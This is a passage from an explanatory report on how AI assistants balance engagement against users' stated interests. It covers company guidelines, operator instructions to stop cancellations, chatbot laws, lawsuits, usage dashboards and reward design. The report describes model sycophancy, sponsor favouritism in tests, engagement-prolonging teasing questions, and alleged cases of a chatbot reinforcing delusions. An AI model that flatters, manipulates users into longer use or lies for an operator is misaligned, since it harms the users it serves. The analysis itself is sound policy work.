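Older models may have done worse partly because OpenAI trained them before it wrote some of the rules. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since a trivial lapse in style counts as much as a serious violation.

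The tests cover every section that applies to text, including "No other objectives", but they average fewer than three conversations per point. A model that pushed paid plans on users in a fifth of the conversations where the subject came up would still have about an even chance of passing three such tests in a row. The prompts also describe simple, everyday situations in short conversations. They can't show how ChatGPT behaves in the second hour of a late-night conversation, or whether it ends more replies with a question than it did last year.

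### Claude's constitution

Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote most of Claude's constitution, with contributions from colleagues at Anthropic and comments from Claude models. Anthropic gives it precedence over its other guidelines for Claude. The constitution applies to the models Anthropic offers to the general public, but not to some specialised ones. It contains fewer rules and more explanation than the Spec, so that Claude could exercise judgment in unforeseen cases.

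Askell and Carlsmith criticise products that serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend improves their lives and not out of compulsion. They say Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them.

The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. The constitution treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, which is almost exactly the manager's situation. It gives her stated goal more weight than the Spec does. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, as the teacher may, Claude should provide it while showing that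 it cares about the person having other sources of support.

The phrase "on reflection" raises the same difficulty as "non-beneficial". Claude has to guess what the teacher would endorse, and Anthropic's training shapes the guess. The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralising, which should discourage bold guesses. It doesn't say how often Claude should remind the manager of her goal before dropping the subject.

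Anthropic takes a similar position to OpenAI on its own revenue. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh the legal and reputational harm its conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. They also don't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. By that standard, Claude should answer a question about cancelling a Claude subscription as it would answer one about cancelling ChatGPT. Finke and Casper measured a small bias towards Anthropic, which suggests that training hasn't fully achieved this.

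### Google, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies appears to have published a comparable account of how its assistant should weigh engagement against users' interests. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mostly concern harmful content. xAI began publishing the system prompts of its assistant, Grok, in 2025. A system prompt is in one way better evidence than a statement of principles, because the model receives it, but it does not show what the company rewarded in training.

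Meta's detailed internal rules for its chatbots became public through a leak. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the rules allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

### When an operator wants to stop customers cancelling

Suppose the manager wants to write her own emails again and tells her email program's built-in assistant that she is canceling. The program's maker has instructed the model to talk customers out of leaving. Whether the two documents allow the model to comply depends on how far the instruction goes.

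| Operator's instruction | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Offer one discount, then explain how to cancel | Allowed | Allowed |
| Praise the product and don't explain how to cancel | Mostly allowed | Claude must at least tell her that it can't help her cancel |
| Tell her falsely that she will lose her saved emails | Unclear | Forbidden |

The first instruction is an ordinary sales tactic. The Spec gives operators "broad latitude", on the theory that operators who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the model to steer customers back to its own products when they ask about other shops, and the model does so. The constitution compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should follow if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Keeping a customer by offering a discount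 is such a reason.

The "No other objectives" rule doesn't help the manager here. It bars the model from pursuing revenue for companies that make language models, and the maker of an email program isn't one. Also, an operator's sales target is a goal that follows from the model's instructions.

The two documents differ on the second instruction. Under the Spec, the assistant shouldn't quietly apply an instruction in a way that misleads the user, so it should normally admit that it can't help with cancelling, unless the operator has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. The constitution makes no such exception. Claude must tell people what it can't help with, whatever the operator wants, so that they can look elsewhere, even if it doesn't explain why.

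The manager wants to leave so that she can improve her writing. Under the constitution, that is also a reason not to persuade her to stay, although Claude would have to weigh it against the operator's instruction. Under the Spec, the operator's instruction overrides the guideline about long-term goals.

The third instruction is to lie to her about the saved emails, which could harm her. In the Spec, honesty towards users is a default that an operator can explicitly override. OpenAI gives the example of a bot called Fred, whose operator wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks Fred directly whether it does, Fred replies that it isn't sure. By the same reasoning, the operator's instruction to lie about the emails would take priority over honesty.

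Other parts of the Spec suggest otherwise. OpenAI's red lines prohibit anyone from using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and the company warns that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies. But the red lines appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the instructions to the model begin, and it isn't clear that they cover a lie about an email subscription. A sensible model would refuse, but the Spec would be clearer if it included this case as an example.

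The third case is easy to settle under the constitution. It lets operators limit what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them, and it forbids deceiving users or manipulating them through false urgency, threats or appeals to emotion. If the assistant argues with the manager at all, these rules protect her better, at least in principle, but Claude 4.5 Opus still sometimes favoured the sponsor in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests.

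If the manager were cancelling a ChatGPT subscription instead, OpenAI would be both the developer and the operator. The company has promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, which is a stricter standard than it requires of its customers. An instruction to talk subscribers out of leaving would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

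### Expert councils and public input

Both companies have asked outsiders for advice. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members mostly study psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. The council advises on healthy use of AI, and OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. The American Psychological Association also reviewed an early draft of the rules for teenagers that OpenAI announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

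Clinicians have had a more visible effect. OpenAI worked with more than 170 of them on how ChatGPT responds to distress, delusions and emotional reliance, and published the results on the day it added "Respect real-world ties" to the Spec. Clinicians are trained to judge whether a reply to someone in crisis is dangerous, but they have no special authority on whether the manager should write her own emails.

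OpenAI has also consulted the public through an exercise it calls collective alignment. In 2025, just over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions on which values differ. The company compared their rankings with what the Spec implied and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some and rejected or postponed others, including proposals to allow political messages tailored to individuals and erotica for adults. OpenAI's notes on the September 2025 update list improvements based on this input but don't connect any of them to engagement.

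In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which 1,002 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution and found the two models about equally capable, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. By the time it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights. It consulted outside experts for its 2026 constitution but has not described a similar public vote.

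A thousand people, if randomly sampled, would be enough to estimate the public's view to within about three percentage points, however many people use ChatGPT. A bigger limitation than the sample's size is that the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. Either company could ask a thousand users which hours of their own use they consider beneficial, and define beneficial use by their answers.

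### Judging one's own case

A critic could object that OpenAI is still in charge, since it writes the Spec, grades its models with another of its own, and can amend rules that become inconvenient. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made a related point about the February 2025 version, which brought all the rules inside the chain of command, so whoever was at the top level could change the others. OpenAI has since moved its root rules above its own system messages, which stops it from overriding them in a particular conversation, but it can still rewrite the Spec.

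The usual reply is that published principles let outsiders catch breaches. A commenter on the copy of Zvi's post at the discussion site LessWrong made a version of this argument. An OpenAI researcher had assured Zvi that the published Spec was the complete one, and the commenter wanted the company to confirm this officially, arguing that a written commitment is harder to abandon later and makes it easier to get other companies to follow. OpenAI has made the Spec easy to copy by releasing it into the public domain, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

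The reply has some force. Outsiders could count OpenAI's changes to its advertising rules only because the company had published them, whereas Meta's chatbot rules drew no criticism until somebody leaked them. Anyone can check whether ChatGPT follows the rule on upselling by telling it that money is tight and asking whether to upgrade. If it answers with a sales pitch, the user can quote the rule it broke.

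It works much less well for engagement. A teasing question at the end of one reply doesn't prove a violation, since the Spec allows follow-up questions, and only OpenAI has the records that would show whether such questions have become more common. An outsider also can't show that the company optimized for "non-beneficial" time without knowing what it counts as beneficial. To make that promise checkable, OpenAI would have to publish its definition and the usage measures it considers when choosing which model to release.

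## What laws, regulators and courts require

OpenAI can change its Model Spec whenever it likes, but it doesn't control statutes or lawsuits. Since 2025, governments have tried three ways of dealing with chatbots that keep people using them. Some laws require reminders that the chatbot isn't human or that it may be time for a break. Others ban techniques that prolong use or make users emotionally dependent. Courts can also make a company pay for harm caused by its design.

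Legislators wrote most of the new rules with companion apps in mind. A few words in a definition often determine whether a rule also covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

### Reminders in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. Its main duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), is to tell users that they are not talking to a human. A company must do this when a conversation begins, though it need not do so more than once a day, and then at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The rule protects adults as well as children, but it contains nothing about breaks. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and users can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

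California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a company that knows a user is a minor to suggest a break at least every three hours, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The law does not require break reminders for adults. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a company must tell adults the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.

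According to the law firm ZwillGen, people injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A 15-year-old might talk to a companion chatbot for three and a half hours every night for a month without the company ever suggesting a break. If each missed reminder is a separate violation, the claim is worth about $30,000.

Neither law would help the teacher much. The first reminder is due after three hours, and his conversation, from eleven to one, lasts only two. California requires the reminders only for children. The manager's two-minute visits would never trigger a reminder.

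Critics also expect people to click reminders away, and no published trial of break reminders in an AI assistant shows otherwise. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, replied in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this process before they become attached. That is plausible, but three hours is a long time to wait for a reminder. A shorter interval would fit his argument better, although people stop reading notices they see often.

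Earlier versions of SB 243 would have limited how companion chatbots seek engagement, but the final law contains neither of the limits described here. One version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". By July 2025 legislators had narrowed this duty to engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025).

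The first version would have come close to banning design for engagement, but it was too broad. It would also have covered a chatbot that offered to comment on the manager's own draft, because that offer encourages usage. The July version would have allowed the offer, but companies and courts would have argued about what counts as emotional manipulation.

### Bans on techniques in other American states

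Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in March 2026 that restrict how companies pursue engagement. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) places them in a "next generation" of chatbot rules because they cover engagement optimization and design.

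Washington's HB 2225 requires companies to tell users that their chatbot is artificial, and to remind adults every three hours and minors every hour. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* adds that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP's *A View from DC* lists examples such as romantic bonds and requests for gifts or purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. Injured users can sue, and Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* reports that a court can award up to three times their losses, capped at $25,000.

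A ban on emotional techniques would probably cover an AI companion that begs a teenager to stay. It might not cover a hint about one more thing, which was the reply that kept people in the conversation longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. That reply worked by making people curious, and a company could argue that it prolongs a conversation without prolonging an emotional relationship.

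MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) listed eleven states with such laws by the middle of the year, including Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Some of the enacted laws' reminder rules apply to everyone, while others apply only to minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* suggests that companies may respond by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, which could extend Washington's protections to children elsewhere.

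### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than the American states in treating overuse as a problem for adults. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules that Singer and Sheehan (2026) consider a move well beyond the early focus of Chinese AI policy on controlling content. The draft required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also required companion services to offer an easy exit and barred them from using design to trap people (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*).

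The draft also asked companies to assess users' emotions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). These assessments could help a company notice that a user has become dependent, but only if the company analyses what the user confides. The same analysis would be valuable to an advertiser, or to a team trying to get the user to return more often.

China's top cyberspace regulator and four other government bodies issued the final rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the rules cover public services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction. They have been in force since 15 July, and Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply.

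ChatGPT is not officially available in China, so in practice the question is which Chinese assistants the rules cover. An assistant that only drafts emails and answers factual questions seems to fall outside them. But if the same assistant spends two hours every night talking with someone about their loneliness, its maker would have trouble arguing that it offers no emotional interaction.

### The EU's proposals on addictive design

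The European Commission has proposed two laws that would affect assistants, but neither has been enacted. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

#### The KIDS Act

The first proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, is also the clearest on general assistants. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 covers both AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but very small companies would have to monitor them afterwards.

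Roeingh doubts that companies can predict when attachment will become dependency, because each message may look harmless and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, even though training can make a model warm and agreeable even if nobody set out to design a "friend".

The article would also bar chatbots, by default, from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations except for safety, which could work against users' stated interests. Suppose a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT on Monday that she wants to learn to write essays without help, then asks it for an essay on Thursday. By default, ChatGPT would have to treat the request as if she had never mentioned her goal. The Commission reasonably worries that memory deepens attachment and collects sensitive information, but an exception for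 goals that a user asks the chatbot to remember would add little risk.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

The second proposal, published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) addresses several problems, including addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation.

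Users would be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, said this right would extend to AI features that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting. The draft would also ban tactics such as making a service harder to cancel than to sign up for and repeatedly asking people to change a decision. The ban on difficult cancellation could apply to the maker of the manager's email program if its assistant refused to explain how to cancel and she had no other easy way to do it.

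Article 10 is one of two further provisions that could affect assistants more than the off switch. It would forbid any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the EU's existing ban on such interfaces covers only online platforms, whereas Article 10 would apply whatever the trader's business model. It would therefore cover OpenAI, though a court might have to decide whether the "interface" includes the words a model writes.

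The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The law on unfair practices protects people from being pushed into transactional decisions they would not otherwise make, so a teasing question that kept the teacher talking until one o'clock could count as unfair even if he never spent any money.

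Under the EU proposal, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, that would be $1.2 billion. New York's maximum penalty, charged every day for a year, comes to about $5.5 million. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the EU proposal, which would apply only twelve months after entering into force.

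*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. An off switch doesn't help people who never open their settings. But it would suit the teacher better than a reminder, because he could set it at the weekend, when he wishes he had stopped at eleven, and it would still apply on Monday night.

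### Whether the rules cover ChatGPT

California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. Creativity Machine's *Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”* stresses that this definition depends on what the product can do, whatever its maker calls it. The law exempts chatbots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT remembers past conversations and some people confide in it, so the law probably covers it.

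New York's definition is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. It also excludes any system "used primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT, since most people use it for practical tasks. It could make a similar argument in Washington, where, according to Hunton, "general virtual assistants" are exempt.

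The table shows what each rule would mean for the teacher if he lived where it applied and talked to a general assistant.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a general assistant? | What he would get between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force | Arguable | At most, a notice that it isn't human |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Probably | No break reminder |
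| Washington's HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | Arguable | At most, a notice that it is artificial |
| China's rules | In force | If it offers continuous emotional interaction | A break prompt at 1 a.m., under the draft |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Yes, if minors can use it | Nothing, because he is an adult |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Yes | A switch for addictive features |

Legislators could answer the objection about definitions by naming general chatbots, as the KIDS Act does. But a rule designed for companions can be silly when applied to general chatbots. A programmer fixing code with Claude doesn't need a reminder every three hours that Claude isn't human. A better rule might apply to the conversation instead of the product, so that an assistant had duties when someone confided in it but not when it was correcting a spreadsheet. The company would then have to classify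 conversations, but OpenAI already does this to keep ads away from sensitive ones.

A wider definition still wouldn't help the manager, because she isn't emotionally dependent on her assistant and no rule in the table would require it to mention her goal. A duty of loyalty to the user might require this, but none of these laws imposes one.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions, mainly because of concern about children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, so the inquiry included makers of general assistants.

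The commission asked how the companies make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and handle the personal information people reveal. The question about making money from engagement is central because outsiders can't see which measures of use a company rewards or how much revenue an extra conversation brings in.

The commission issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published the answers. Its earlier study of social media and video services began in December 2020, and the report came out in September 2024. A similar delay would put this report in 2029, by which time the companies will have replaced the products the commission asked about.

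### Lawsuits over design for engagement

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

As part of their argument, the states allege that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. They also allege harm to users' critical thinking, the claim in these cases that is closest to the manager's problem.

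Individuals have sued too. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another case, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to kill him, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety. In an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT.

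To win on the ground that a design is defective, a plaintiff generally has to establish three things:

1. The chatbot is a product in the legal sense, and not just a service or a set of ideas.
2. Its design was unreasonably dangerous, which plaintiffs often show by pointing to a safer design that the company could have used.
3. The design caused the injury.

The most important ruling on the first step came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, which she filed after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the design was defective or caused the death. Character.AI and its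 co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury heard the case.

No court appears to have found after a trial that an AI assistant's pursuit of engagement was a defect. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI could argue that a less flattering design was available, since the company withdrew its flattering April 2025 update and evidently had a less flattering version to go back to. Causation is harder to prove, because even if someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, a court would have to decide whether a different reply would have changed what happened.

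Lawsuits could reveal a good deal even if the plaintiffs lose, because each side has to hand over relevant records before a trial. These might include A/B test results and the measures OpenAI used to choose between versions of its model, though settlements can keep such records private. Liability also does little about small harms, because hardly anyone would sue over losing two hours of sleep or never learning to write an email.

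### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits all three approaches. A company can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, so the government can't forbid a character to say "I'll miss you," just as it can't edit a novel. The argument is stronger for an assistant than for a social media feed, because an assistant composes what it says.

Courts have so far ruled cautiously. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway declined at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Neither decision settles how a state may regulate chatbots, and rules for adults would face more resistance than rules for children.

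Reminders are the safest of the three from legal challenge, but some are safer than others. American courts give governments some room to make businesses state plain facts about their products, such as "you are not talking to a human." "Take a break" is advice, so a company could object that the state is forcing it to express an opinion about how its customers should spend their time. California's break reminder may therefore be easier to challenge than New York's notice, even though it is more relevant to overuse.

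A legislature could avoid part of the problem by regulating what a company optimizes instead of what its chatbot says. For example, it could forbid companies from using session length or return visits as a reward signal. Such a rule wouldn't prohibit any sentence, so an assistant could still ask a teacher about tomorrow's lesson if that was useful to him. But a regulator could enforce the rule only by inspecting training records, and it would also have to cover A/B tests.

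## Designing an assistant around the interests its user states

The new laws on chatbots don't require the manager's assistant to act on her goal, but its maker could still design it to do so. The design would have five steps:

1. Ask the user about goals and limits.
2. Store the answers where the user can read and edit them.
3. Act on them when a request conflicts with them.
4. Check later whether the user is glad of the result.
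5. Let the user revise the goals.

*Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on recommendation software, argues that software can't work out people's second-order preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences, from their behaviour. The manager wishes she didn't want a draft every time, but someone who is happy never to write another email would leave exactly the same record of requests. The paper concludes that software could hardly avoid asking.

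### The manager's goal, step by step

Suppose the assistant asks the manager in her first week whether there is anything she wants to keep doing herself or get better at. She says she wants to write better without help. That is too vague to act on, so the assistant asks a few more questions and stores her answers.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Which emails? | Awkward ones, such as complaints and refusals |
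| How many? | Two a week |
| When should the assistant ignore the goal? | When she says she is in a hurry |
| When should it ask again? | In eight weeks |

The model has to receive the record of the user's goals each time she uses it, and an email program without memory can't supply that record. She also needs to be able to see the record, because having a goal that the assistant has misunderstood on it is worse than having no goal recorded.

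Now she pastes in the supplier's email. For two emails a week, the assistant would do better to ask before drafting: "You wanted to write some of these yourself. Shall I comment on your attempt, or draft it?" If it wrote the draft and mentioned her goal underneath, she would already have seen the answer and have little left to practise. If she says she is in a hurry, it writes the whole draft and doesn't mention the goal again until another suitable email arrives.

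The paper *Position*, which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, proposes a similar arrangement. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does the task, a "collaborator" that thinks it through with them or a "coach" that challenges them. When the model objects, it would give a brief reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

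After eight weeks, the assistant asks her how it went. A general question would probably get a polite yes, so it asks about particular emails, including some it drafted because she was busy. For example, it asks whether she is glad she spent fourteen minutes on the reply to the supplier. It could also show her an awkward email she wrote alone in the first week beside one from the eighth. If she used the assistant less, that wouldn't count as success by itself, since she might just have had fewer emails.

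She can then keep, change or drop the goal. She can always get a draft immediately, but a change to the goal might take effect the next day, so that she doesn't drop it in a moment of impatience.

### Claude's usage dashboard

Anthropic has built parts of this design. On 9 July 2026 it released a test version of a dashboard called Reflect, for free users and individual subscribers with Claude's memory switched on. People Anthropic interviewed wanted to know how often to use AI and which tasks to leave to humans, according to *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). The dashboard summarises up to a year of a person's chats, including the main topics and when the person uses Claude most.

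It also sometimes shows a question, such as what is the "one thing you want to keep doing yourself" even if Claude would be faster. The manager would have an answer ready, but Anthropic says that the information in the dashboard stays there and isn't used for anything else. She could discuss the question with Claude in a chat, and Claude's memory might retain her answer, but Anthropic describes no step that would make Claude act on it when she pastes in the supplier's email.

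The dashboard's time controls do act on what users say. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users can have Claude show a reminder after a chosen amount of daily use, which they can snooze or dismiss. They can also set quiet hours for particular days. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a message saying that they set this time aside, and they can click "Continue" or come back later. The help page says "Neither is a hard lock", and the announcement calls both "reminders of your own preferences".

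These reminders avoid the main faults of Claude's unrequested bedtime advice, since the user asks for them and picks the hour. At the weekend, the teacher could set quiet hours to begin at eleven on school nights, but it is less clear whether they would stop him. Anthropic describes the quiet-hours message as appearing when someone opens Claude, and by eleven he may already be half an hour into a conversation. A break reminder would reach him then, but it counts the whole day's use, so an afternoon of lesson planning could trigger it before he has said anything about his evening.

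#### The criticism that it promotes use

The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports TechCrunch's argument that the dashboard is "quietly selling you on AI". A list of everything Claude has done for someone makes Claude seem indispensable. The dashboard also suggests features such as Projects, which keep the background to a piece of work in one place. People who set these up will find it harder to switch to a rival. The Verge pointed out that the dashboard is meant to help people use Claude less, yet it prompts them to discuss their usage with Claude.

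Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* says that the feature shows "where you might try something new" and pairs each observation about a user's skills with a next step, like creating a project. In Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, the reporter followed a suggestion to set up a fact-checking template and found it helpful. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told the reporter that the company wanted people to meet their goals more efficiently and "hopefully get off of Claude". Linthicum added that the dashboard didn't yet show time spent partly because Anthropic hadn't been tracking it, since the product team "didn't want to maximize" it.

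A suggestion that leads to more use can still be good for the user, as the reporter's experience shows. The risk is that suggestions take no account of a person's goals. One of Anthropic's examples is an observation that a user often reworks email drafts in their own voice. For the manager, that reworking is the only writing practice she still gets. A tip on getting Claude to imitate her voice would save her time but end the practice, while a tip to write the first draft herself would serve her goal. She could get either tip, because Anthropic's framework includes deciding which tasks to keep as well as which to hand over.

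Anthropic doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people set quiet hours, or how many click "Continue".

### An experiment with self-set limits on phones

The evidence on limits that people set for their own phone use is much better. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. The tool closed an app when someone reached its limit. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but some people could get more time immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't get more time that day.

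Nobody paid participants to set limits. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that 89% of those who had the tool used it. According to the original paper, 78% set limits that restricted their app use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group with the tool used the six kinds of app for 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the comparison group, and the effect faded only slightly. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

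It may seem odd to pay for a restriction that anyone could impose on themselves for free by putting the phone down. The researchers explain it with a model of temptation. Before the evening comes, a person values x minutes of use at u(x). When it comes, they choose as if those minutes were worth

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of the temptation. Suppose the teacher's u(x) is 60x − x²/2 and his γ is 60. Planning ahead, he would choose 60 minutes, but on the night he stays for 120. If he expects a temptation of only 40, he predicts 100 minutes. He then has a reason to want a limit, because he foresees most of the problem, but he will still underestimate how late he stays up.

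Participants in the comparison group underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

Habit makes temptation more costly. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three after that. If people ignore this effect when they choose, a simplified version of the model gives

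long-run overuse = direct effect of temptation / (1 − h)

where h is how many more minutes a day a person wants for each extra daily minute that has become a habit. With a direct effect of 22 minutes and an h of about 0.54, long-run overuse is 48 minutes a day. That is the researchers' own estimate from the full model, and it amounts to 31% of use.

The gains in well-being were small. People with the tool were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them for longer than they meant to. But their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. It rose by 0.09 among those the researchers paid to cut back, mostly because they could concentrate better.

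#### How far this applies to assistants

The teacher's late nights look much like the problem the experiment addressed, but Claude's quiet hours are weaker than most of the limits in it because one click on "Continue" gets past them. Apple's and Google's built-in phone limits are similarly easy to override. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short delay might work better if temptation fades quickly, because someone deciding what to do a few minutes from now is less likely to decide on impulse. They are studying the different delays in separate work.

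The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. The researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without this help. Most phones and platforms already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus, which is also where Claude's are.

The manager would need a limit on tasks instead of time, such as eight drafts a week, and nobody has tested one.

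### Putting stated interests into training

A quiet hour doesn't change what the model says. If the company wants the model itself to serve people's stated interests, it has to reward the model for doing so. Instead of relying on instant ratings, it could ask consenting users a week or a month later whether the assistant's help was good for them and brought them closer to their goal.

*Position* recommends using such follow-ups first to evaluate models, and only later, once researchers have validated them, to train models. The obvious difficulty is that one answer might cover fifty replies, and the company can't tell which of them deserved the credit. The paper describes three ways to deal with this, from cheapest to most expensive:

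- Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. Researchers would still have to confirm that these features lead to better outcomes.
- Train a second model, called a value model, to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out for the user.
- Collect whole conversations along with what people said about them later, and train the assistant to prefer the kind that people regretted less.

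To see how the second method works, suppose the value model estimates the chance that the teacher will say next week that he was glad of tonight's conversation. The reward for each reply is the change in that estimate:

reward = estimate after the reply − estimate before it

The estimate starts at 0.60. Good advice on tomorrow's lesson raises it to 0.75, which earns a reward of 0.15. At half past eleven the assistant can wish him good night, which leaves the estimate unchanged, or ask a teasing question, which lowers it to 0.65 and gives a reward of −0.10. The rewards for a whole conversation add up to the last estimate minus the first, regardless of the number of messages, so the assistant gains nothing just by making the conversation longer. According to the paper, this technique helps to assign credit but doesn't determine what the company should measure.

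#### Inferring what people would say

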